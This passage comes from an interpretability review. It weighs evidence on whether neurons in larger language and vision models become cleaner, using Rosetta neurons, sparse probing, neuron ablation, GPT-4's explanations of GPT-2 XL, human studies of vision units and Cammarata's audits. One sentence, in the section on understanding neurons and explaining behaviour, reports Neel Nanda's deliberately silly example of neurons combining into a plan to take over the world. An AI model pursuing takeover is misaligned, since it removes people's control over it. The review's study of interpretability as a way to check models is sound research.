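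All Pythia models trained on the same data, so the larger ones hadn't seen more code. The shift also seems specific to matched neurons, because preferences stayed fairly stable across model sizes in three random samples of 1,000 unmatched neurons at each size. Qwen2.5 showed the same contrast between matched and unmatched neurons.

The result fits Huang and colleagues' finding that larger models retain rarer features from the same data. But rarity alone can't explain it, because conversation is much less common than code in the Pile and its share still fell. Code may contain many features that are individually rare but very useful for prediction. The matched set also depends on the OPT models, so the shift could partly reflect what larger OPT models learn about code.

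The categories are broad, too. "Mathematics" contains only computer-generated exercises, while scientific papers from arXiv count as formal text. A neuron that detects semicolons might have all its top passages in code without representing anything specific to programming. The ratio also combines all neurons, so it can't show how specialised each one is. If 24% of top passages are code, a quarter of the neurons might respond almost exclusively to code, or every neuron might have about five code passages among its top 20.

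### One neuron as a JavaScript filter

The researchers tested specialisation in single neurons by trying to pick out JavaScript from CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions in six programming languages. Its training set has 58,025 JavaScript functions with about 16 million tokens, roughly 6% of the total. The researchers chose one Rosetta neuron and one unmatched neuron from layer 16 of Pythia-6.9B. For each, a language model had labelled the Pile passages that activated it most strongly as JavaScript. The researchers chose both neurons before testing any on CodeSearchNet, so they couldn't pick a neuron for its success there.

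They scored each function by a neuron's average activation on it and selected the highest-scoring ones until they had 16 million tokens. They then continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on these functions and measured its perplexity on new JavaScript. A perplexity of 3 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens.

| Training data | F1 | Perplexity on JavaScript |
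|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 6.73 |
| Random functions | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Unmatched neuron's selection | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Rosetta neuron's selection | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| All the JavaScript | 1.00 | 3.01 |

F1 combines the share of the selection that is JavaScript with the share of all JavaScript that the selection includes. The two shares are nearly equal here because the selection is as large as the real JavaScript set. The Rosetta neuron's selection was therefore about 98% JavaScript, and training on it worked as well as training on the real set.

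The unmatched neuron did better than expected from its F1 score. Its selection contained little more JavaScript than a random sample, yet it achieved about three fifths of the improvement in perplexity that real JavaScript gives over random functions. The neuron often selected PHP, another language for building websites, and Dravid and colleagues describe it as responding to web programming more broadly. It might represent that broader feature quite cleanly, but an F1 score for JavaScript can't distinguish such a neuron from one that mixes unrelated features.

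The score of 0.98 may also overstate the Rosetta neuron's purity. CodeSearchNet contains only code, so the neuron could also respond to legal documents or recipes without lowering its score. Averaging over a whole function can also turn many unreliable responses to single tokens into a reliable score. Finally, this neuron was the most strongly activated of those labeled JavaScript, so it shows how selective a shared neuron can be rather than how selective most are.

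## Testing neurons against features chosen in advance

The JavaScript test covered one neuron in one model. Researchers can apply the same approach on a larger scale by starting from a list of labelled features, finding the neurons that respond to each, and comparing models of different sizes. Two groups did this with the Pythia models and drew nearly opposite conclusions. One found that larger models concentrate the average feature in fewer neurons, and the other found that clean neurons decline as models grow. Most of the disagreement arises because the groups measured different things.

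### Sparse probing

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether the input has some feature. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, limited their probes to at most $k$ neurons of one layer. Such a $k$-sparse probe predicts that the feature is present when

$$c + \sum_{j \in S} q_j m_j > 0, \qquad |S| \le k$$

where $m_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, $S$ is the chosen set of neurons, and training fits the weights $q_j$ and the constant $c$. With $k = 1$, the probe is just a threshold on a single neuron. If one neuron predicts the feature as well as a hundred do, the model has concentrated it in that neuron.

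A layer has too many possible sets of neurons to test them all. Ranking neurons by how much their average activation differs between inputs with and without the feature is crude, but it worked almost as well as much slower methods. Across models and features, the best single neuron reached an average F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.57 for a random neuron, and eight neurons reached 0.89.

The list had more than 100 features in ten collections, including the language of a text, the programming language of a file, parts of speech, compound words such as "social security", and the occupations of people mentioned by name. The seven Pythia models ranged from 70 million parameters (12,288 neurons) to 6.9 billion (524,288 neurons).

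A high score doesn't show that a neuron responds only to the feature tested. For the compound words, Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons that were almost perfect on the test set but were active for a huge variety of unrelated phrases in a broader sample of text. One neuron that detected the titles of scientific papers had an F1 above 0.95, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of its other activations were on section headings.

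Part of this problem arises because the feature is far more common in the test set than in ordinary text. Consider a neuron that is active on 95% of tokens with the feature and 1% of all other tokens. If a fifth of the test tokens have the feature, the neuron's F1 is about 0.95. But if one in a thousand tokens of ordinary text has it, 91% of the neuron's activations there are on tokens without the feature.

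### Three patterns of change

On average, predicting a feature took fewer neurons in larger models. A single neuron could predict facts about people and some features of context, such as the programming language, well only in models above a certain size. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that models learn features roughly in order of how much each reduces the loss, so less useful ones appear later. The allocation model of Dravid and colleagues orders features the same way.

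Features for parts of speech and compound words were about equally concentrated in models of all sizes. The smallest models concentrated some of the simplest text features in fewer neurons than the larger models did. One explanation is that larger models split a feature among more specialized neurons. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting in online posts.

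Splitting can lower a probe's score even when each neuron still responds to only one feature. If those three uses of capitals were equally common, the best single neuron in the large model would fire on only a third of all capitalised words. Its F1 would be 0.5, compared with 1 for the small model's neuron, although all four neurons isolate a feature perfectly.

A probe with $k = 3$ would recover the full score, but that wouldn't prove that the feature had split, because a feature spread over three polysemantic neurons would give the same result. Gurnee and colleagues point out that checking whether only one of the neurons is active at a time can distinguish the two cases. This check doesn't work for combined features. A model might represent "living female footballer" through separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing football, which are all active together.

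### Disabling a French neuron

Some of the cleanest neurons responded to French text. To see how much a model relied on such a neuron, Gurnee and colleagues fixed its activation at zero and measured the loss again. The loss on French text rose by an average of 8% in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter one. The loss on text in other languages barely changed.

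Wang, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Emergence*, repeated the test on models with 70 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters and also found a smaller effect in larger models. They took this as a hint that monosemanticity declines with size, and proposed that the decline is a key reason larger models perform better.

The inference is weak because the loss rose substantially only on French at all three sizes, so the neurons were still selective in the largest model. The model's reliance on any one of them shrank, but some shrinkage is expected when a model has many more neurons. The larger model in the 2023 test has 43 times as many neurons as the smaller one, and the effect was 40 times smaller. Relative to an average neuron's share of the model, the French neuron therefore mattered about as much in both. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but dilution among more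 neurons would produce this result without any loss of purity.

Backup neurons are another possible explanation. If ten neurons respond to French and any nine are enough, removing one does little harm, however cleanly it responds to French. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) gives an extreme example from two Llama-3.2 models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Masking any one, two or three of four critical neurons did only mild damage, but masking all four increased perplexity by up to five or six orders of magnitude.

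Other parts of a model can also compensate for a missing one. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports this for factual recall and finds that a model is more likely to withstand the removal of its more important components. A small effect from removing a component may therefore even indicate that it is important. When Gurnee and colleagues removed neurons for facts about people one at a time, they found very little effect on the model's answers and listed redundancy as a possible reason.

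None of this shows that larger models have more backups for French, which the explanation depends on. One could test this by removing progressively larger groups of French neurons from models of each size. If groups that make up the same share of their models do similar damage, dilution is enough to explain the trend. If the damage stays small until the last few French neurons are removed and then jumps, backups are the better explanation. Neither result would conflict with the rising selectivity of Rosetta neurons, because how much a model relies on a neuron is different from how pure the neuron is.

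### Scoring a thousand random neurons

The same group later looked for more direct evidence. Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, scored a neuron's response $z$ to an input by how far it lies from the neuron's average:

$$\phi(z) = \frac{(z - \bar z)^2}{S^2}$$

where $\bar z$ is the mean and $S^2$ the variance of the neuron's responses. Over all inputs, $\phi$ averages about 1 for every neuron. A neuron whose responses stand out on one kind of text has a high average there and a low one elsewhere.

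The researchers drew 1,000 random neurons from each of six Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and used three of the 2023 collections: nine natural languages, nine programming languages and nine sources of text. For each neuron, they found the label with the highest average score. They compared the neuron's scores on texts with that label to its scores on all texts, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The statistic fell as models grew, apart from an anomaly in the smallest model on programming languages, and the researchers concluded that larger models are less monosemantic.

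Some idealised neurons show what this measures. All of them are either on or off, and the nine languages are equally common:

| The neuron is on for | Average score on its best label | Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic |
|---|---|---|
| All French texts | 8.0 | 0.89 |
| One fifth of French texts, those about fishing | 8.8 | 0.18 |
| Texts about fishing, equally common in every language | 1.0 | 0 |

All three neurons are perfectly clean. The measure is high for the first, much lower for the second because that neuron is more specific than the label, and the same for the third as for a neuron that mixes features unrelated to language. If larger models have more neurons for features outside the nine labels, or for narrower features within them, the statistic will fall even if no neuron becomes less clean. The average score on the best label also fell in larger models. Features outside the labels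 would explain that drop, but narrower features wouldn't, as the table shows.

Results vary greatly with the choice of labels, even within one model. Wang and colleagues also measured how often a neuron's highest scores fell on texts outside its best label. In the 70-million-parameter model, with the threshold set to select 1% of neurons, this happened 5.2% of the time for natural languages, 21.8% for sources of text and 67% for programming languages. They acknowledge that their results depend heavily on the labelled datasets, and they consider only the natural languages consistently reliable. For natural languages, the ten best neurons had high F1 scores at every model size, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that clean neurons are disappearing.

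Random sampling adds a further problem because it estimates the share of clean neurons, not their number. If the smallest Pythia model had 120 language neurons and the largest had 1,200, a random sample of 1,000 neurons from each model would contain about ten language neurons for the smallest and two for the largest.

The falling statistic is consistent with polarization because a random sample consists almost entirely of unmatched neurons. Suppose the matched share drops from 2.5% to 0.5%, as in the earlier example, while the average score rises from 3 to 6 for matched neurons and falls from 1.5 to 1.4 for the others. The average over all neurons then falls from 1.54 to 1.42. The two studies would conflict only if the score also fell among matched neurons, and nobody has reported that comparison.

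### The reply, and a measure based on weights

In *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) replied to the first of the two papers by Wang's group. They used an indirect measure from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that requires no labelled features and is calculated only from a neuron's offset and the length of its input weight vector.

The idea comes from a small geometric model in which $n$ features, only one of them present at a time, share two dimensions. Their directions are evenly spaced around a circle. To recover each feature exactly with a ReLU, the network needs an offset of

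$$b = \frac{\cos(2\pi/n)}{\cos(2\pi/n) - 1}$$

which is 0 for four features, −1 for six and about −4.2 for ten. The weight vectors must also get longer. A strongly negative product of offset and weight length therefore suggests that many features share the space.

By this measure, Yan and colleagues found no consistent relationship between monosemanticity and model size. Pythia-410M looked more monosemantic than Pythia-6.9B, but Pythia-1B looked less so than Pythia-1.4B. The two largest GPT-2 models looked more monosemantic than GPT-2 medium, while the still larger GPT-Neo-2.7B looked less monosemantic than all three. They added that comparing different models may be unreliable because their training data and methods differ.

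That objection is fair for GPT-Neo, which comes from a different developer and was trained on different data. It is weaker for Pythia, whose models were all trained on the same data in the same order. Even so, the Pythia models differ in shape as well as size. Pythia-1B has 16 layers and Pythia-1.4B has 24, but both have 8,192 neurons per layer, so comparing them can't show what happens when layers get wider.

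The measure itself is also unreliable, because the geometric model behind it describes features compressed into a vector such as $h$, not features that share neurons. Gurnee and colleagues say that other factors could produce the same pattern in the weights. They mainly used the measure to compare layers, and concluded that the first quarter of a model's layers mix features the most. Wang and colleagues used their own score and found the most mixing in the middle layers, with less in the first and last layers. The choice of labels may explain part of this disagreement. If the only labels were languages, an early neuron that responds to several unrelated fragments of German words would appear to represent a single feature, German.

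The reply therefore shows that one indirect measure has no steady trend, which is a reason to doubt a general decline. It doesn't address the experiments with disabled neurons, which were the main evidence in *Learning from Emergence*.

Yan and colleagues also argued that monosemanticity helps performance within a single model. They found that direct preference optimisation, which fine-tunes a model on pairs of better and worse answers, made activations for different inputs less similar, and they treated this as a sign of monosemanticity. However, they measured similarity by the cosine between activation vectors, which stays the same when the whole layer is rotated. Rotation can turn neurons that each represent one feature into thorough mixtures of features, as in the 45-degree example, so the measure can't detect whether features line up with neurons.

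Both groups reported better performance, one from inhibiting monosemanticity and the other from encouraging it. In a shortened training run, suppressing the highest-scoring 2% of neurons in two middle layers of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model raised its average accuracy on three benchmarks, tested without worked examples, by 1.9% in relative terms. Penalising similar activations during fine-tuning raised Llama-2-7B's score on a toxicity test from 44% to 56%. Neither experiment shows how purity changes with model size. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review, says it is unsettled whether to encourage or inhibit monosemanticity.

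### Newer models

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, give more recent probing results for models of different sizes, although their aim was to compare neurons with transcoders. A transcoder is a separate network trained to reproduce what an MLP layer does, using a larger set of rarely active features. For each of 113 classification tasks, such as judging sentiment or recognising code, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained one probe on a single neuron, counting its positive and negative activations separately, and another on a single transcoder feature. They measured each probe by its AUC, which is the probability that it scores a random example with the property higher than a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

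| Model | Neurons | AUC, best neuron | AUC, best transcoder feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 172,000 | 0.811 | 0.762 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 350,000 | 0.833 | 0.794 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 442,000 | 0.851 | 0.806 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 180,000 | 0.834 | 0.792 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 348,000 | 0.854 | 0.832 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,000 | 0.847 | 0.802 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 459,000 | 0.856 | 0.845 |

The best neuron predicts these properties slightly better in the larger models of each family. If clean neurons were becoming rarer, we would expect the opposite. But transcoder features improve by at least as much, so larger models may represent the properties better in general without aligning them more closely with individual neurons.

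The same study shows that a high probe score can be misleading. For 1,500 two-word phrases, single neurons reached an average AUC of 0.988, but the text that activated each chosen neuron most strongly contained the phrase in close to 0% of cases. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, the figure was 20.1%. This mixture-of-experts model has many more neurons (about 2.8 million) but uses only a small part of them for each token. The difference suggests that a model with many more neurons can have single neurons dedicated to some very specific features, though Gemma 4 26B-A4B is also newer and has a different architecture.

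### Where probing and the allocation model disagree

The probing results are harder to reconcile with the theory of Dravid and colleagues than with their measurements. Under the allocation model, common, useful features should gain the most purity as networks grow, and parts of speech are surely among them. But the best neurons for parts of speech hardly improved across a 43-fold increase in the number of neurons, and the best neurons for some simple text features got worse.

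An F1 score can't exceed 1, so it could hide improvement in neurons that were already close to perfect. A rise in isolation from 100 to 1,000 would barely change the score. Splitting could explain some of the declines, but the allocation model has a fixed ranking of features and doesn't allow one to split into several. If splitting is common, the important features of a small model may no longer be the right units for describing a large one.

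Applying both methods to the same features would help to settle this. For each labelled feature, one could find the best neuron at every Pythia size, check whether that neuron has a match in OPT, and measure how much of the neuron's variance the feature explains in ordinary text rather than in a balanced test set. If matched neurons became purer for the same features as models grew, that would support the allocation model. If they became purer only because narrower features had replaced broad ones, the rise in selectivity would mostly reflect specialisation.

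## People and AI systems reading neurons one at a time

Probing can only test for features that researchers have already thought of. Researchers can also choose a neuron, examine what activates it, and try to describe that in words. People used to do this by hand, but since 2023 language models have done much of the work. Two such analyses of the same network, three years apart, produced estimates of 1.7% and about 70% for the share of neurons with a single meaning, even though this should be the most direct way to measure it.

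### GPT-4 reads GPT-2 XL

The lower figure comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI project in which GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain the procedure in *Automated Interpretability*. GPT-2 XL processed 50,000 passages, and for each neuron GPT-4 received the 20 passages that activated it most and wrote a short explanation. A second copy of GPT-4 was given only the explanation and predicted the neuron's activation on every token of test passages. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

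Most explanations scored poorly. OpenAI reported more than 1,000 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8, but the average in layer 10 was 0.147. Scores dropped in deeper layers, and dropped steeply as the explained model grew. OpenAI thought this steep drop might be because later layers are harder to explain.

The low scores for larger models may mean that those models have more mixed neurons, but some were due to the limits of GPT-4, which explained the neurons at every size. Average scores rose with the capability of the model that wrote the explanations, and GPT-4 still wrote worse ones than people did. If larger models have neurons for subtler concepts, GPT-4 will fail to explain more of them, even if each neuron represents only one concept. OpenAI acknowledged that a badly explained neuron could represent many concepts, or one concept that people have no word for.

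One experiment suggests that the neurons themselves were part of the reason for the poor explanations. Bills and colleagues searched layer 10 for directions, or weighted combinations of neurons, that GPT-4 could explain well. They alternately explained a direction and adjusted it to fit the explanation better. The resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, higher than about 98.5% of neurons, so GPT-4 could explain some things in that layer. The comparison favors the directions, though, because they were adjusted to be easier for GPT-4 to explain and the neurons were not.

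EleutherAI's Delphi system has since cut the cost of automated scoring by a factor of about 150, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026). Delphi uses open models, and its judge only has to identify which passages activate a feature, not how strongly each token activates it. Dravid and colleagues used the same kind of test to check how well GPT-5.4 judges images.

### What a score leaves open

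Suppose a neuron is active on four unrelated features, all rare and equally common, and the explanation names only one of them. On ordinary text, the correlation is then about 0.5. Now suppose that the neuron is perfectly clean but the explanation is four times too broad, such as "years" for a neuron that responds to only a quarter of all years. The correlation is again about 0.5. If the explanation covers part of what activates the neuron, or the neuron responds to part of what the explanation covers, and both are rare, then

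$$\rho \approx \sqrt{\frac{p_{\text{small}}}{p_{\text{large}}}}$$

where $p_{\text{small}}$ and $p_{\text{large}}$ are the frequencies of the narrower and the broader set of tokens. The same score can therefore come from a mixed neuron or from a bad description of a clean one.

The 1.7% figure refers to 5,203 neurons whose explanations captured more than half of the variance, as Chan notes in *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. That corresponds to a correlation above about 0.71. If a neuron has two equally common meanings and its explanation names only one, the correlation would be about 0.71. An explanation can also name both meanings. One that scored at least 0.8 was "technology-related words, specifically focusing on Linux and robots", which does not sound like a single feature.

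Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the best explanations by sampling 300 of the about 1,700 that scored at least 0.8. For each one, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fitted the explanation, and searched a large collection of text for other words that activated the neuron. The neuron was active 64% of the time when a word fitted the explanation, and the explanation fitted only 50% of the time when the neuron was active. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was inactive on "Thursday" in one sentence and active in another about the Declaration of Independence.

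These error rates are high for the top 0.6% of neurons, but the test was strict. It treated any activation above zero as a response, so a faint activation on an unrelated word counted as much as a strong one.

The original scores missed many of these errors because they relied on only ten passages per neuron, five with top activations and five random. In an example from Huang, Geiger and colleagues, a neuron responds only to "2000", but its explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". The test can catch this mistake only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance of catching it is about 0.5%. The researchers also found almost no correlation (−0.1) between the original scores and their own, but all 300 explanations had original scores between 0.8 and 1, and this narrow range makes the low correlation weaker evidence against the original scores.

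They also tested whether the model used these neurons as described. If a neuron represents years, giving it the activation it has for another year should change how the model completes a sentence such as "The year after 2023 is". They found no evidence of this effect. When they trained probes to recognise the concept in an explanation, probes on 16 neurons with similar explanations reached an F1 of 0.73, while probes on 16 random neurons from the same layer reached 0.69. In GPT-2 XL, even concepts with an apparently dedicated neuron seem to be spread over much of the layer.

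So the 1.7% is an unreliable count of clean neurons. It leaves out clean neurons that GPT-4 couldn't describe and includes neurons whose descriptions were wrong about half of their activity.

### People read vision models

People did not find the units of larger models easier to interpret either. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, compared nine image models, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. They had expected size to help, partly on the idea that larger models can give more features a unit of their own. A unit was usually a channel, which applies the same detector at every position in the image, but in the transformers it was a neuron.

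For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then judged which of two new images activated it more. The score was the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 50%. The researchers sampled 84 units per model and showed each one to 30 people. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed their quality checks.

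Scores were around 80% for all nine models, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. ConvNeXt and the vision transformer did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. Training on 400 million images instead of about one million didn't raise the average score. The larger dataset may have made later layers easier to read and earlier ones harder.

As with GPT-5.4's prediction test, a high score shows that people can predict a unit's behaviour, not that the unit has one meaning.

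The 80% also depended on using the most extreme images. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two models with new images from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. Performance dropped dramatically, even though only about 10,000 in a million images would activate the unit more strongly than these. The units that people understood best in the easy version weren't reliably the best understood in the harder ones. This is a problem for any reading based on top activations, including GPT-5.4's verdicts on 20 images per neuron.

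They also expected units that respond to few images to be easier to understand, but found no meaningful relationship. Researchers who measure a unit's selectivity therefore can't assume they are also measuring how easy it is to understand.

The study doesn't contradict the polarization that Dravid and colleagues report in vision models. Its largest model is about the size of their smallest, so the two studies cover almost entirely different sizes. A random sample is also a poor way to detect changes in a small group. If 2.5% of units were exceptionally clean, a sample of 84 would contain about two. The sample also doesn't represent all units equally, because the researchers chose a layer first and then a unit within it.

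Using people to test neurons is also expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. At that rate, testing GPT-2 XL's neurons would cost more than a million dollars, so large surveys of neurons now rely on AI systems.

### Cammarata's audits

Nick Cammarata started the 2023 project by proposing that GPT-4 could explain neurons. In October 2026, now at Goodfire, he returned to GPT-2 XL with newer AI tools. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now estimates that about 70% of neurons in a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The sampling error is about 4 percentage points either way, too small to be the estimate's main weakness.

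Cammarata's essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length, gives higher figures for Qwen3-32B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and that another 7% have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand about 2 to 4%. He calls the audit preliminary and says he found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. A technical companion paper was to follow.

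Cammarata thinks earlier researchers, himself included, gave up too early on neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in a frontier model responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali text and encoded web addresses. At first he thought the mixture was arbitrary. When he decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words in them, and the Bengali had a similar explanation.

Cammarata attributes most remaining cases to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that detects one feature starts to respond to related ones, which may then lead to others. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Under superposition, by contrast, a network can combine features because they rarely occur together, whether or not they are related. If Cammarata is right, a neuron's meanings should all trace back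 to its original feature. Researchers could test this by following the neuron through versions of a model saved at different stages of training, such as those published by Pythia's developers.

The essay also says that bigger models learn narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. One example is a neuron that responds to the righteous satisfaction of finding that a cheap purchase worked better than an expensive one would have. In 2023, GPT-4 would have had trouble guessing such a description from 20 passages, and no probing study has tested for this feature. Cammarata reports that neurons for feelings and social cues are among the most common he has found.

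### How loose is "one main job"?

Neel Nanda objects that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, IBTimes UK reports. The definition can change a feature's isolation score. Suppose that "iy" accounts for half the variance of the neuron that detects it, "diy" for a quarter and "do it yourself" for a quarter. No measurement of the neuron can settle whether these are three features or one feature with offshoots. If they are three, the isolation score of "iy" is at most 1, and the neuron is a borderline case. If they are one, there is no interference, and only noise limits the score.

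The image neuron for cat faces and car fronts raises the same question. The V shape is a convincing explanation because it also predicts what the neuron ignores. The neuron responds to fox faces and pool tables but not to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. But according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. The rest of the network may use the neuron to detect V shapes, two kinds of object, or both.

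A determined reader can find a common theme in almost any list. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic account of the essay, describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and ceramic tiles, and explains that Italy produces them all. The network might group them that way, but a reader might also have found such a theme in a random list.

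The value of the 90% figure depends on how often this happens. If the auditors recognise every pole that has one job, but also find one job in a fraction $f$ of those that don't, they will report $c + f(1-c)$, where $c$ is the true share of clean poles. A report of 90% would then mean that 80% are clean if $f$ is 0.5, but only 50% if $f$ is 0.8. One could estimate $f$ by adding fake neurons to the audit, each made from the top passages of two unrelated real ones. It would also help to have the auditors predict what activates a neuron before seeing the answer, as long as the test included moderate activations, where people's understanding failed in Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment.

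Methods that look for several meanings have the opposite bias. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses a group of AI agents to break a neuron's activations into small units of meaning and sort these into clusters. The agents then check each cluster's description against the neuron's real activations and revise it. The paper reports that this reveals polysemanticity that a single description hides. Such a method would probably find three clusters in the "iy" neuron, where Cammarata sees one job with two offshoots. Both accounts of what activates the neuron would be accurate, but the neuron would count as clean only under Cammarata's.

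Cammarata's essay partly answers this kind of objection, although he wrote it before the dispute. He thinks of neurons less as detectors and more as gates that control what passes through the network, which makes monosemanticity "almost the wrong question" for him. He would rather ask what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out. This may well be the better way to understand a network, but it doesn't defend the 90% figure, which is about monosemanticity.

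### Understanding neurons and explaining behaviour

Nanda also worries that even if every neuron made sense individually, dangerous behaviour could come from a combination. In a deliberately silly example from Hindustan Times, the neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world whenever it is active together with a representation of socks.

Arora and colleagues tested neurons in combination by tracing the circuits behind particular behaviours. Circuits made of MLP neurons were as sparse as circuits made of SAE features. They then built a complete method for locating circuits of neurons that causally affect the output. Zhengxuan Wu worked on both this study and the 2023 study that found no causal role for individual GPT-2 XL neurons. The results are compatible because the earlier study changed neurons based on GPT-4's descriptions of them, while the later one selected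 neurons for their effect on the output.

A circuit can be sparse even if its neurons are polysemantic. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and a model performs 100 tasks, each with a circuit of 100 neurons. Every circuit uses only a tenth of the layer, yet the average neuron belongs to ten circuits. If the tasks are unrelated, that neuron could be highly polysemantic. Arora and colleagues' result is a good reason to study neurons instead of replacing them with SAE features, but it can't show how many neurons have only one meaning.

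### What this implies about size

The three efforts to read neurons give three different answers about size. GPT-4's explanations got worse as models grew, people did about equally well on vision models of all sizes, and Cammarata reports cleaner neurons in a larger model. His figures are the only ones that point to improvement with size, and they come from the least controlled comparison:

| Reader | Model | Unit | Standard | Share that met it |
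|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-2 XL | neuron | explanation captures over half the variance | 1.7% |
| Cammarata with AI tools (2026) | GPT-2 XL | neuron | one main meaning | about 70% |
| Cammarata with AI tools (2026) | Qwen3-32B | pole | one main job | about 90% |

The first two rows cover the same network, yet changing the reader and the standard raised the figure by 68 percentage points. Moving to a much larger and newer model added only about 20. Mowshowitz rightly warns against treating the rise from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like improvement.

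Even the last 20 points may have little to do with size, because the two models also differ in training data and more than six years of design changes separate them. Cammarata blames part of the difficulty with older networks on their architecture. According to Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender cómo funciona*, a Spanish account of the essay, he thinks design flaws kept their deeper layers from learning well. If so, a small model with a modern design might be as clean as Qwen3-32B.

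The unit being counted also changed, from neurons to poles. In GPT-2, the function $\phi$ never returns less than about −0.17, so a neuron has practically only a positive pole. Qwen3 multiplies the output of its nonlinear function by a second weighted sum of $h$, which can make an activation strongly positive or strongly negative. If 10% of poles fail the test, then 80 to 90% of neurons have two clean poles. But a neuron's two poles may have unrelated roles. If they always did, no neuron in Qwen3-32B would be monosemantic in the usual sense, even if every pole were clean.

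If we accept the figures despite all this, GPT-2 XL would have about 215,000 clean neurons. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons, or about 1.64 million, of which 1.3 to 1.5 million would have two clean poles. The number of clean neurons would then have grown as $N^{1.1}$, slightly faster than the total number of neurons. Dravid and colleagues found exponents of only 0.5 to 0.7 for Rosetta neurons. Growth as fast as $N^{1.1}$ couldn't continue for long, since the share of clean neurons can't exceed 100%. The calculation mostly illustrates how much the two results differ.

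Auditing all the Pythia models by one standard would be far more informative. A fixed reader would still be at a disadvantage with larger models, as GPT-4 was in 2023, so it would help to repeat the audit with readers of different ability. If the share of clean neurons fell with model size when a weak reader judged them but not when a strong one did, the decline would reflect the weak reader's limits.

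### Ninety percent clean or mostly mixed

Dravid and colleagues say that Rosetta neurons become purer while the great majority of neurons, which have no match, remain mixed. Cammarata's estimate seems to contradict this, because if about 90% of neurons are clean and only a few percent have a match, nearly all clean neurons must be unmatched.

That could be true if the matches measure agreement between models more than the purity of neurons. Clean neurons can go unmatched when two models isolate different rare features or divide the same subject differently, and this seems especially likely for neurons as narrow as the one for bargains.

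In language models, Dravid and colleagues also judged selectivity by a neuron's output weights, while a reader mostly examines what activates the neuron. A neuron for a social cue probably favours no particular tokens, so its vocabulary kurtosis would be close to zero, as it would be for a neuron with no recognisable function.

Narrower neurons also get lower isolation scores, because the score depends on how common a feature is. If a neuron with a score of 20 becomes a hundred times narrower and keeps the same weak responses to everything else, its score drops to about 0.2, even though its strongest activations look cleaner. So if larger models learn narrower neurons, the variance-based score could fall while the same neurons look more isolated to a reader of top activations.

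A neuron's two poles, its positive and negative activations, can cause a further mismatch. If each pole represents one feature and contributes equal variance, both features have isolation scores just under 1, so neither dominates the neuron. If a neuron in another model shares only one of these features and represents something else equally at its other pole, the correlation between the two neurons is only 0.5. An audit of poles would still pass both neurons on every criterion. Among the language models that Dravid and colleagues used, this can matter only for Qwen2.5, because neurons in Pythia, OPT and GPT-2 never have strongly negative activations.

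The vision results are harder to dismiss because GPT-5.4 did read those neurons, and its instructions let it accept even a hard-to-name pattern as one feature. It still judged fewer unmatched neurons to be monosemantic in larger models. Cammarata would presumably answer that a single look at 20 images isn't enough, since he had studied InceptionV1 for thousands of hours before he noticed the V shape. But a hasty judge would also miss subtle patterns in matched neurons, and the share of those judged monosemantic rose with size. For haste to explain both trends, unmatched neurons would have to become harder to describe as models grow, while matched ones become easier. That is possible if the matched neurons represent the features most familiar to people, but it fits poorly with the claim that bigger models have neurons that are easier to recognise. A high share of clean neurons at one size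 also doesn't rule out a decline, since the share could have fallen from 95% to 90%.

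## How to tell a bimodal split from a uniform shift

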